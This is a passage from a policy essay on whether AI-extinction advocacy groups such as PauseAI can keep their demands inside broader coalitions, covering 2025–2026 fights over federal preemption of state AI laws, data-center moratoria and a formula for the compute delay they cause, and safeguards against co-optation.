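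Blackburn, whose state is home to the country music industry, then negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. Their version of the moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an undue burden on AI. Critics thought that condition made the exemptions nearly worthless. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, saying that Congress could not block the states until it had passed laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

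The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost, and Republicans were trying to override state laws again by November. The important decision was Blackburn's, and she had in effect said what she wanted in exchange for her support.

Republican governors, state attorneys general, children's advocates and musicians had all opposed the moratorium. Leicht credits popular opposition that reached senators through Blackburn and Steve Bannon, but says PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's campaign. California kept its power to regulate frontier developers largely because of people worried about children, music and states' rights. Extinction-focused groups could not have won that vote alone, so an offer that satisfied the other opponents would seriously threaten those groups' cause.

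### Executive action

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the next attempt in November. Supporters hoped to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but the version Congress passed in December left it out. The same month, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

A president can't repeal a state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington nonprofit, has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

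The order set a pattern for later legislation by exempting state child-safety laws from the federal law it asked for. Tech Policy Press attributes this exemption to key lawmakers' insistence on protecting children. The order also exempted data-center infrastructure and states' own purchases and use of AI. The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress kept exemptions in all three areas and added consumer protection and fraud.

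The list of exemptions covers much of what the coalition's parents, consumer groups and data-center opponents want from their states. It does not exempt rules on frontier developers or rules written specifically about AI at work, and the second omission would give the unions their own reason to object.

### Pairing children's safety with preemption

Blackburn published her own draft on 18 March 2026, based on the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, with narrower preemption than the White House wanted. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which had just signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, told The Daily Signal that House leaders would probably try to trade minimal children's standards for broad preemption. He thought the Kids Online Safety Act might pass both chambers if Congress took it up separately, which is a good reason for parents not to make concessions to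 get it.

In June, the White House met the American Principles Project, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and other groups, most of them conservative, and separately met companies reported to include Apple, Meta, Google and xAI, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. Some of the advocates pressed for a narrower override because they feared that the White House's version would sweep away most state rules on children and technology. They expected children's groups to agree only if strong federal rules on the same subjects replaced the state ones. Meeting that condition would protect children but would not preserve state laws on frontier models.

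Blackburn's office said the package would not include "blanket" preemption, but the negotiators had not published a text, so outsiders could not check which laws it would override. By late June the talks were in trouble because, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), children's groups were uneasy about overriding state laws, White House factions disagreed about how far the override should go, and the House's version of the Kids Online Safety Act had no duty of care. Free-market critics also disliked the deal. The James Madison Institute thought the children's bills would restrict speech online and urged the administration to walk away.

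In July the House passed a bipartisan package of children's bills (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*). The House had still not passed the duty of care in August, when Maurine Molak, a Texas mother who lost her son David, urged Congress to strengthen the Kids Online Safety Act (Cook, 2026, *San Antonio mother urges Congress to strengthen Kids Online Safety Act*).

Megan Garcia, the bereaved mother who spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, rejected this trade, saying parents would not accept a bad AI law to get a good Kids Online Safety Act. "We don't trade lives", she told Curi. She wants Congress to act on AI as well as social media, so a weak AI law would itself be a loss to her.

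Her statement is the clearest refusal on record from the group the bargain was meant to win over. But it is one parent's account of what other parents think, and she gave it when there was no finished bill. She also did not define a bad AI law. Some parents might not think an override was bad if it kept every state rule on chatbots and children and removed only rules about how laboratories train their models.

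| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it offered | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Broadband money, in one version | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | AI laws outside a list of exemptions | National rules, including some for children | Recommendations only |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, audits, disclosure of layoffs | Sponsors rewrote it as the FRONTIER Act |
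| Blackburn's talks, June 2026 | "Some" AI laws; no published text | Kids Online Safety Act, NO FAKES Act, age checks | No law by December |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on the catastrophic risks it covers | Transparency and independent assessment | Override dropped in November |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care for AI firms, power to block unsafe models | No law by December |

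### The opposite trade

Extinction-focused groups could also betray their partners by accepting federal rules on frontier AI in a deal that strips other people of their state laws. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published as a draft on 4 June, raised this possibility. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that leading laboratories would also have been audited twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates were among those who objected.

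Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, also opposed the override, though he praised the bill's attention to catastrophe and loss of control. He said state laws already did far more for Americans on child safety and consumer protection, according to ArcaMax. He was partly defending his own cause, since he also thought the bill too weak on advanced AI. But he defended the parents' laws too, when he could have asked only for tougher frontier rules.

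Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override before introducing the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. The override now applied only to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules covered, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The change addressed the central concern of Public Knowledge, a technology policy consumer group, which now backed the bill, according to Trahan's office.

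This is the best evidence that a present-harm group would accept an override aimed only at frontier laws, though it comes from a sponsor advertising her bill. Public Knowledge would have gotten federal rules in exchange for the state ones. But those rules might have been weaker than what California was about to consider, and the states could not have strengthened them.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that offered safety groups more. It would have let the government stop the release of a dangerous model, a power close to the pre-release approval on the ladder, and it would have overridden state AI laws. A group that cared only about extinction might reasonably have accepted it.

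Bills drafted by industry can leave everyone worse off. Anthropic circulated one to lawmakers in October, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

### The bills of late 2026

By December the three leading frontier AI bills had dropped the override. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none of them would preempt stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

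Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, released in November, would set a federal floor, so states could go further. It is the least demanding of the three bills and has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It is the only one of the three with a clear frontier demand, because it would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

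In her office's announcement of the SAFE AI Act, Rep. Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and her fellow sponsor Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. A Republican who wants to protect her own state's laws is a useful ally against a federal override, whatever she thinks about extinction.

Because these bills are mainly about frontier models, they would do little for someone with a complaint about a chatbot or an employer. But a parent can still go to her state legislature, so no other group has to lose protection in exchange for the frontier rules.

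The difficulty is getting enough votes. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's new version, although she says they are still talking, and Maloy is the SAFE AI Act's only Republican backer. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Adam Thierer, an analyst who favors light regulation, predicted in October that there would be no compromise without preemption of state laws on frontier models. If he is right, the override will return in 2027 as a condition of getting 60 votes in the Senate.

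### Has the coalition held?

So far the coalition has not accepted this trade. Present-harm groups helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, unions and consumer groups opposed the override in 2026, and Steinhauser defended state child-safety laws when he could have kept to his own subject. Garcia publicly rejected the trade. Democrats also turned against the override. Jacobs and Beyer said in October that they disliked the July FRONTIER Act because it would preempt state law, and by December even its Democratic author had removed the override.

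But none of this required much sacrifice. The broad overrides threatened the parents' and unions' own laws, so they had reason to fight them whether or not they cared about frontier AI. Blackburn's package ran into trouble partly because the two chambers disagreed about the duty of care, and nobody asked parents to accept or reject a finished text.

To really test the trade, Congress would need to make a better offer. It could propose the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act with its duty of care, the NO FAKES Act, and a guarantee for every state law on children, privacy, work and zoning. In return, the bill would permanently override state laws on the development of frontier models and replace them with a duty to publish safety plans. Parents, performers, unions and residents would lose almost nothing they had campaigned for, so their organizations' endorsements of the final text would show how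 much they valued the frontier demand. Garcia's answer would matter more than it did in September.

Congress could offer a national ban on recursive self-improvement in exchange for overriding every state AI law, including those on chatbots. An extinction-focused group that expects AI to kill everyone within ten years would find that very hard to refuse. If the deal passed, the parents who had supported the group would lose their state laws.

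## Do rules on present harms slow frontier AI as a side effect?

Most supporters of the state laws that Congress might override want safer chatbots, fairer hiring or a quieter township, and have no view on how fast OpenAI trains its next model. Their rules might slow that training anyway. If so, absorption into the coalition would do less harm to an extinction-focused group's goal, because working on its partners' demands would also delay frontier AI.

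How much a rule slows frontier AI depends on which part of a laboratory's work it constrains. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a laboratory might divide its computing power: 64 per cent for research and training that make models more capable, 19 per cent for serving customers, 4 per cent for filters that catch misuse, 4 per cent for other research, and 7 per cent idle. The real shares may be quite different, and Larsen and Dean want companies to publish audited figures.

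### Where the $156 billion comes from

The most quoted figures on local opposition to data centers come from Data Center Watch, a research project funded by the AI security company 10a Labs. It reports that opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of projects in 2025 and $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives the 2025 total as $156 billion in one paragraph and $152 billion in another. Its *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects in that quarter. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check the list.

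The larger problem is that these totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones. An earlier Data Center Watch count separated them, finding $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over about two years, according to Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy. Blocked projects made up only 28 per cent of the combined value.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
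|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent, citing Data Center Watch | About two years to spring 2025 | Blocked or delayed | Not given | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | "Dozens" | $152–156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

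The figures for April to June are from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae is a separate tracker, and McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that Relae's 16 cancellations compare with seven in the same months of 2025. Relae's $64 billion is unrelated to the older $64 billion figure, which the law firm McGuireWoods still used in August 2026 for projects blocked or delayed. Adding up the rows could count a project twice if it was delayed in the winter and canceled in the summer.

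### Moratoria and ballot measures

New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year stop to state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more (Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state*). In May, data centers requesting nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid. The legislature had passed a stricter one-year bill in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature. Maine's legislators passed a ban until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project already under development (Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*).

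Texas acted more briefly. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for data centers to join the grid until the state had audited them. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reported that the grid operator had already planned some of the audits. Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, reported that environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again by 18 November, so that part of the halt lasted at most three and a half months.

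By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, and more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026). Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) found that most of the local moratoria were pauses while officials wrote standards. Some local governments adopted moratoria without having received a proposal, including Harpersville, Alabama, for six months and Independence County, Arkansas, until 2031 (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

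News organizations disagreed about what voters decided on 3 November, though they were mostly describing the same ballots. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives the fullest count, from the election site Ballotpedia. Voters took the restrictive side on 40 of 41 local measures, approving 27 that limited data centers and defeating 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

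Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that CNBC also counted 41 measures in 10 states, but described all of them as restrictions. Mahoney (2026) wrote in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters outside Harwood had either banned construction or halted every planned facility. Ballotpedia's list doesn't support that, since only 17 of the 40 measures were full or partial bans, three were six-month moratoria, and nine had no legal force. Ballotpedia also lists six measures from earlier in 2026, and voters favored limits in all of them. Including those six, voters favored limits in 46 of 47 measures, the total reported alongside Sanders's December speech.

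Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, notes that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centers. Several of the Ohio towns banned only data centers using more than 25 megawatts. None of the measures closed one that was already running.

### Canceled or moved?

Of Relae's 16 cancellations, seven came from formal denials by local governments, four from local zoning bans, and five from developers withdrawing. Nobody seems to have tracked what the 16 developers did next.

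Some data center projects are cancelled, while others move a short distance. In Prince William County, Virginia, an appeals court upheld a ruling that struck down the county's rezoning, and both companies gave up a development worth billions, according to an article from the University of Florida. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for a national moratorium by citing a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. The free-market Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* also points to relocation, but concludes that state control is "largely an illusion" because another state will always build.

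The data centre industry as a whole kept growing. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports the real estate firm's finding that construction set a record in the first half of 2026 and Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest market. That looks like relocation, though Atlanta may also have had spare power. The vacancy rate in the main markets was 1.4 per cent, so a company that loses a site can't easily rent existing space instead. This shortage is the best reason to think that blocked projects cause some delay even when the developer finds another town.

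Moving to China would be harder for American AI laboratories than critics of moratoria suggest. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner warns that each month of delay sends investment to China, Europe and the Middle East. But Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one. A laboratory that couldn't build at home would more likely go to Europe or the Gulf. For an extinction-focused group, that could be worse than no delay, because a later American law on training would be harder to enforce there.

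Many data center projects are late for reasons other than local opposition. As many as half of those due to open worldwide in 2026 could be delayed, and up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity showed no sign of construction in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The causes included shortages of power and grid equipment as well as opposition. In parts of the United States a grid connection takes five to seven years, the head of the utility NextEra said in remarks reported by S&P Global, so developers increasingly build their own power plants. When a town refuses a project that has no electricity, the refusal accounts for only part of the delay.

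### Turning blocked projects into days

A simple formula gives a sense of scale. Suppose a laboratory's computing capacity multiplies by *g* every year. Opponents block a share *b* of it, and developers rebuild a share *r* of the blocked part elsewhere. The laboratory then has 1 − *b*(1 − *r*) of the capacity it would have had. It reaches the level it should have reached once growth has made up the gap, which takes

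ln(1/(1 − *b*(1 − *r*))) / ln *g* years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, opponents block 10 per cent and half of that moves, the laboratory has 95 per cent of what it wanted and is about 20 days behind.

The evidence is better for *g* than for the other variables. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk on AI progress, cites Epoch's estimate that the computing power used to train the leading models grew about fourfold a year. Total capacity probably grows more slowly, so 2.5 to 4 is a reasonable range for *g*.

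The share blocked has to be estimated from several sources. If 28 per cent of Data Center Watch's $198 billion for the first half of 2026 was blocked outright, that is about $56 billion. Adding Relae's $64 billion gives $120 billion over nine months, a rate of $160 billion a year. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors they would spend roughly $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers and the equipment inside them. If the blocked projects would have added to that spending, opponents stopped about a fifth of the intended building.

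A fifth is probably too high. Developers announce a project's full value at the start and spend it over several years, and many companies besides those four build data centers. The calculation also treats a fifth of new construction as a fifth of all capacity, although existing data centers keep running. But it leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they expected to lose. There is no count for *r*, so the table shows a half and zero.

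| Share blocked (*b*) | Share relocated (*r*) | Delay if *g* = 2.5 | Delay if *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 days | 14 days |
| 20% | 50% | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 20% | 0 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 0 | 9 months | 6 months |

On these figures, the whole American movement against data centers may have set computing capacity back by about a month in its strongest year so far. The scenario in the last row would require something like a national halt, such as the one in Sanders's moratorium bill, and assumes that none of the lost capacity goes abroad.

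### Who goes short

The leading laboratories would be delayed by less than a month, because they would be the last to run out of computing power. *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, includes the objection that zoning can't price out AI companies any more than it can make Elon Musk homeless. When space is scarce, its price rises, and the richest buyers still get it while universities, startups and ordinary businesses go without.

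A laboratory can also shift computing power from customers to research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that lost a tenth of its capacity could keep all of its research going by roughly halving what it gives to customers. It would lose revenue, and investors would eventually notice, but a company that believes it is close to a decisive advance might accept that for a year.

Restrictions on sales could therefore speed up research for a while. If a rule halved customers' use of the laboratory's models and the laboratory gave the spare capacity to its researchers, their share would rise from 64 to 73.5 per cent. By the same formula, with *g* at 4, research would run about five weeks ahead of schedule. This mechanism underlies Leicht's worry that companies might stop releasing their best models and keep using them internally.

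### If algorithms matter more than chips

In the formula, progress depends only on computing power. But Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two ways to make AI more capable: spending more computing power on training, or finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. Finding better algorithms doesn't require a town council's approval.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in training, so about 29,000 of them could do 10^26 in 100 days. They would draw around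 40 megawatts, under the threshold of New York's moratorium. Newer chips would need less power.

OpenAI's data point the same way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, examines how badly 13 of OpenAI's models predicted unseen text after their initial training. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. More computing power can hardly explain the speed-up, because each further improvement normally takes much more of it than the last. However, the test text came from OpenAI's own code, and the company has published only one such series.

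*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on a forum for AI safety researchers, guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of progress. If algorithms advanced independently of computing power, a blocked data center would slow only the remaining 20 to 40 per cent, and the four-week delay in the table would shrink to about 6 to 11 days.

But they don't advance independently, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. The essay lists computing power as one of the inputs, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on computing power also drives algorithmic progress, and finds that AI's abilities then grow in proportion to computing power. In that case the four-week figure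 holds. But the model assumes that AI can't improve itself through software alone. Many extinction-focused campaigners fear that it will, and for those who expect it to, the lower figures are more realistic.

### Copyright

Of the other channels, copyright suits bear most directly on training, because they concern what goes into a model. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books it had taken from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup had already ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

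Anthropic could have owed far more. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work willfully copied, which for 500,000 books comes to $75 billion, or about two-fifths of Anthropic's valuation that month. A verdict anywhere near that might have slowed a leading laboratory more than all the zoning boards in Pennsylvania. But the writers who sued sensibly settled, because they wanted to be paid and a bankrupt company couldn't pay them.

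If a laboratory that spends $30 billion a year on computing power took the whole $1.5 billion from that budget, it would have 5 per cent less computing power for one year. That would set it back two weeks if *g* is 4, and then it would recover. Licenses for future training data would be a lasting cost, but one that Google can pay more easily than a startup can. Udio, a company whose AI generates music, settled with Universal Music in October 2025 and agreed to build a new service on licensed recordings. The agreement changes how Udio trains its models, but music generators are not expected to cause human extinction.

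### Chatbots and children

Child-safety rules almost entirely govern how AI products are sold. California's law on companion chatbots lets people it protects sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In November 2025, Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Neither the law nor Character.AI's decision limits what a laboratory may train, and teenagers' conversations are a small part of what the leading companies sell.

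The rules do use some computing power, because a company has to check users' ages and screen what its chatbots write. If a strict law doubled the filters' share of capacity in Larsen and Dean's example from 4 to 8 per cent, and the company took all of the extra capacity from research, the delay would be about two and a half weeks, as much as from a fairly successful year of blocking data centers. But the company could more easily take that capacity from customers or idle machines.

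Lawsuits may matter more for the precedents they set. In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's case proceed and treated the Character.AI app as a product, so its maker could be liable for defects in its design. If courts apply the same reasoning to a model that helps someone attack a power grid, developers will have a reason to test more before release. PauseAI UK sought something similar in its campaign for a liability law. But courts impose liability only after harm occurs, which would be impossible after human extinction.

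### Hiring and bias

Rules on employment and bias mostly bind the employer that uses an AI system. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation. An employer can comply by paying an auditor or by dropping the tool and reading résumés itself. If it drops the tool, the software company that supplied it loses a customer, and the lab whose model that company rents loses a little revenue.

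Such rules would affect frontier development only if they reduced revenue enough for companies to buy fewer chips. A 5 per cent loss of revenue, matched by an equal cut in computing power, would again mean a delay of about two weeks. Only a very broad set of laws would cost the laboratories that much, and investors might cover the gap, since they are paying for what they expect AI to earn later. Unions that want human oversight of medical decisions or a safety operator in every truck have good reasons of their own, but those rules are unlikely to slow OpenAI's research.

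### What a few weeks are worth

For comparison, Larsen and Dean propose that, from January 2027, companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power to make models more capable. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Under the delay formula, cutting the share from 64 per cent to 15 also sets research back by just over a year if *g* is 4. Both estimates are rough, and the match may be luck.

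Larsen and Dean think even an extra year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to put a lasting agreement in place. By that standard, six weeks gained by blocking data centers are useful only if somebody is negotiating the agreement during them. If PauseAI US spent 2027 at zoning hearings, it might help gain some of those weeks, but it would have less time to persuade members of Congress to use them to seek an agreement.

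## How can a group keep its own demand inside a coalition?

Even if a pause group stays out of zoning hearings and keeps demanding a pause, it can help win a law whose contents other people decide. Users of the forum LessWrong debated this danger in the summer of 2026, in the comments on a fundraising appeal by PauseAI's head of strategy, Matilda da Rui, and its chief executive, Maxime Fournes. In the appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, they argued that politicians who privately accept the case for a pause won't act on it until organized voters demand one. A member of the European Parliament had told them this in February.

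### The railroad commission

A reader who posts as TsviBT, and who still favors the campaign, passed on an objection from a group chat. The objection is that campaigners against AI are gathering a large and angry public but are not especially good politicians, so people who are better at politics will take this public over for their own ends. For example, AI companies might set up a self-regulating body, get it onto the panel that licenses AI research, and then shut down their competitors' work while continuing their own. Or governments might sign a treaty with an exemption for "safety" research wide enough to let somebody build a superintelligence.

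The precedent TsviBT mentioned was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 after years of complaints from farmers and merchants about railroad rates. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish it because, he wrote, it satisfied the public's wish for supervision while supervising almost nothing. The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that the railroads had wanted federal regulation to end their price wars. Other historians disagree, with some reason, since Congress strengthened the commission in 1906 and 1910 and it then refused rate increases that the railroads badly wanted.

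Another reader replied that the example is about the takeover of a regulator, not a movement. If it is a warning, it applies to every attempt to regulate AI, including one that experts arrange quietly with ministers. TsviBT answered that private negotiation has some natural protection that a public movement lacks. The American cap-and-trade talks of 2009 are evidence against that, because environmental groups negotiated in private and still made concessions.

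### What PauseAI relies on

PauseAI's organizers accepted that co-optation was a real threat but said that good design could prevent it. Their main safeguard is a precise demand, which they call "tamper-evident" because members should notice if a politician offers them something other than a treaty to pause frontier AI. Fournes added that a movement built around a precise request is much harder to capture.

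The demand survived September 2026, when many newcomers joined the British branch. Fournes asked supporters that month to press President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and to press Britain to convene a summit on such a treaty. But the nuclear freeze campaign's demand was just as precise, and Congress still weakened it.

This kind of safeguard protects only the wording that members know. A treaty with a generous research exemption would still be called a pause treaty, and few of the people who signed up in September would read its annexes. PauseAI leaves most of the drafting to policy groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its organizers said that everyone in the field would have to check serious proposals for ways they could be subverted, so the safeguard depends on other organizations' lawyers as much as on PauseAI's members.

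The leaders are also less attached to the pause than the group's name suggests. Da Rui and Fournes call it "an instrument, not our end goal" and say they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. Fournes said the movement's real product is a large body of people who understand catastrophic risk and could also back red lines or an international agency. This flexibility partly answers Leicht's worry that a movement gets stuck on outdated demands, but it would also give a leader an easy way to justify accepting a weaker deal.

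The second safeguard is a federation of national chapters. Each chapter adopts the same mission statement, public positions and code of conduct, and may add to them but not contradict them. Chapters use the name under a license that the global organization can revoke, and they refer important press requests upward. The links between chapters have been useful at least once, after a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines that would consider a company's contribution to extinction risk. An Australian director raised the idea with other chapters, and within minutes a representative with experience in climate campaigns warned that companies could turn it into the sort of sham scheme they had used for greenwashing.

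### The break with PauseAI US

The federation faced a harder test around the beginning of September 2026, when PauseAI emailed supporters that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the email. PauseAI had listed PauseAI US on its website as a national organization in its network, though the two had separate leaders. PauseAI said it supported pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, holds that working for the AI companies or defending them is wrong, and that there is no polite way to say so.

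Both organizations still demanded a pause, so the quarrel was about conduct rather than a change in demands. But it shows a limit of the federation. PauseAI could disown the American leaders, but their group still had the name, and several readers suggested that PauseAI change its own. One had hesitated to join PauseAI UK after assuming that it endorsed Elmore's style. If PauseAI US ever adopted a weaker demand, many people would attribute it to PauseAI.

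### Members with other grievances

Training is meant to keep members focused on extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI, and he saw a real danger of PauseAI "simply becoming an anti-AI vehicle." His figure is a guess from one small chapter, but the mixture is not confined to Australia. A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a thread on an effective altruism forum, complained that many members were trying to unite all opponents of work on AI.

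The Australian chapter accepts these members but keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. When somebody raises data centers, its volunteers try to keep to the facts and then bring the conversation back to extinction. Volunteers who want to write to their member of parliament get sample emails, and an experienced colleague can join their first meeting.

This method is sensible and takes little effort for a chapter with a few dozen spokespeople. It would be harder to apply to thousands of members who talk to reporters at marches or expect a vote on what the chapter does next. It may also work less well when other groups share the platform. A PauseAI supporter who went on the London march in February recalled that the group's speaker did not mention extinction. PauseAI wrote in its fundraising appeal that people worried about present harms had converged on a pause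 at the assembly after the march, but the supporter disputed this and thought nobody there had changed their mind. That is one person's memory, but PauseAI was asking for money and had the stronger motive to see agreement.

### A precedent in Prohibition

The last of PauseAI's safeguards is nonpartisanship, which is meant to stop either party from taking over the whole movement. The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, is probably the best precedent for combining nonpartisanship with a single demand. It campaigned only against alcohol, whereas the Woman's Christian Temperance Union had also taken up prisons, labor and votes for women under the motto "Do Everything". The League organized through Protestant churches and supported any candidate in either party who would vote its way, even one who drank. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition,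 in January 1919.

The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and some of its supporters expected beer to remain legal. Wayne Wheeler, the League's lawyer, helped write the Volstead Act, which set the limit at half a per cent alcohol. The League thus kept its demand through a broad alliance and also shaped the definitions, a task PauseAI expects others to do for it. The strict limit probably lost Prohibition some of the support it needed, and the country repealed it in 1933. The League also had paid organizers and regular church collections, whereas PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries.

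PauseAI's safeguards are therefore better at stopping its members from changing the demand than at stopping governments and companies from granting it in name only, which was the objection's main concern. Even specialists can find it difficult to tell a useful concession from a sham one. Legislators who wrote the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois have asked the leading companies to bind themselves by an agreement that outside parties would verify. According to the California State Senate, the legislators stressed that the agreement would not replace state, federal or international action. Without the outside verifiers and that condition, the plan would look a lot like the self-regulating body in TsviBT's comment.

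### Looser and narrower alliances

Other arrangements protect a demand by limiting how much the partners share.

| Arrangement | Example | How it protects the demand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off alliance | Joint letters on a single bill | The partnership ends with the vote | Partners have no reason to take up the demand |
| Written exit terms | A coalition's red line on preemption | Everyone can see when somebody crosses the line | It rules out deals the group might want |
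| Separate organizations | Encode, a youth group | Each one speaks only for its own constituency | None of them need ask for a pause |
| Coalition formed around a treaty | Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition | Partners accept the demand when they join | Few may join |

One-off alliances are the most common. More than 250 organizations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Children's Advocacy Institute, signed the letter in Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*, which opposed adding a ban on state AI laws to a defense bill. In Tech Oversight Project's *Coalition Letter* (2026), a technology watchdog joined 13 groups concerned with children, disability rights, the tech industry and AI safety. They asked Democratic members of Congress to disavow an endorsement from Leading the Future, a political fund that supports preemption. An extinction-focused group can sign such a letter quickly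 and has no further obligations. But it gains little for its own demand, because everyone is defending laws they already wanted.

A group can still earn goodwill by signing its allies' letters. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute signed a letter asking Congress to center workers in AI legislation, after it had already been sent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, one of the letter's four leaders, had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration two months earlier. Signing a letter takes little effort and helps a group avoid the suffrage groups' mistake of taking support without returning it.

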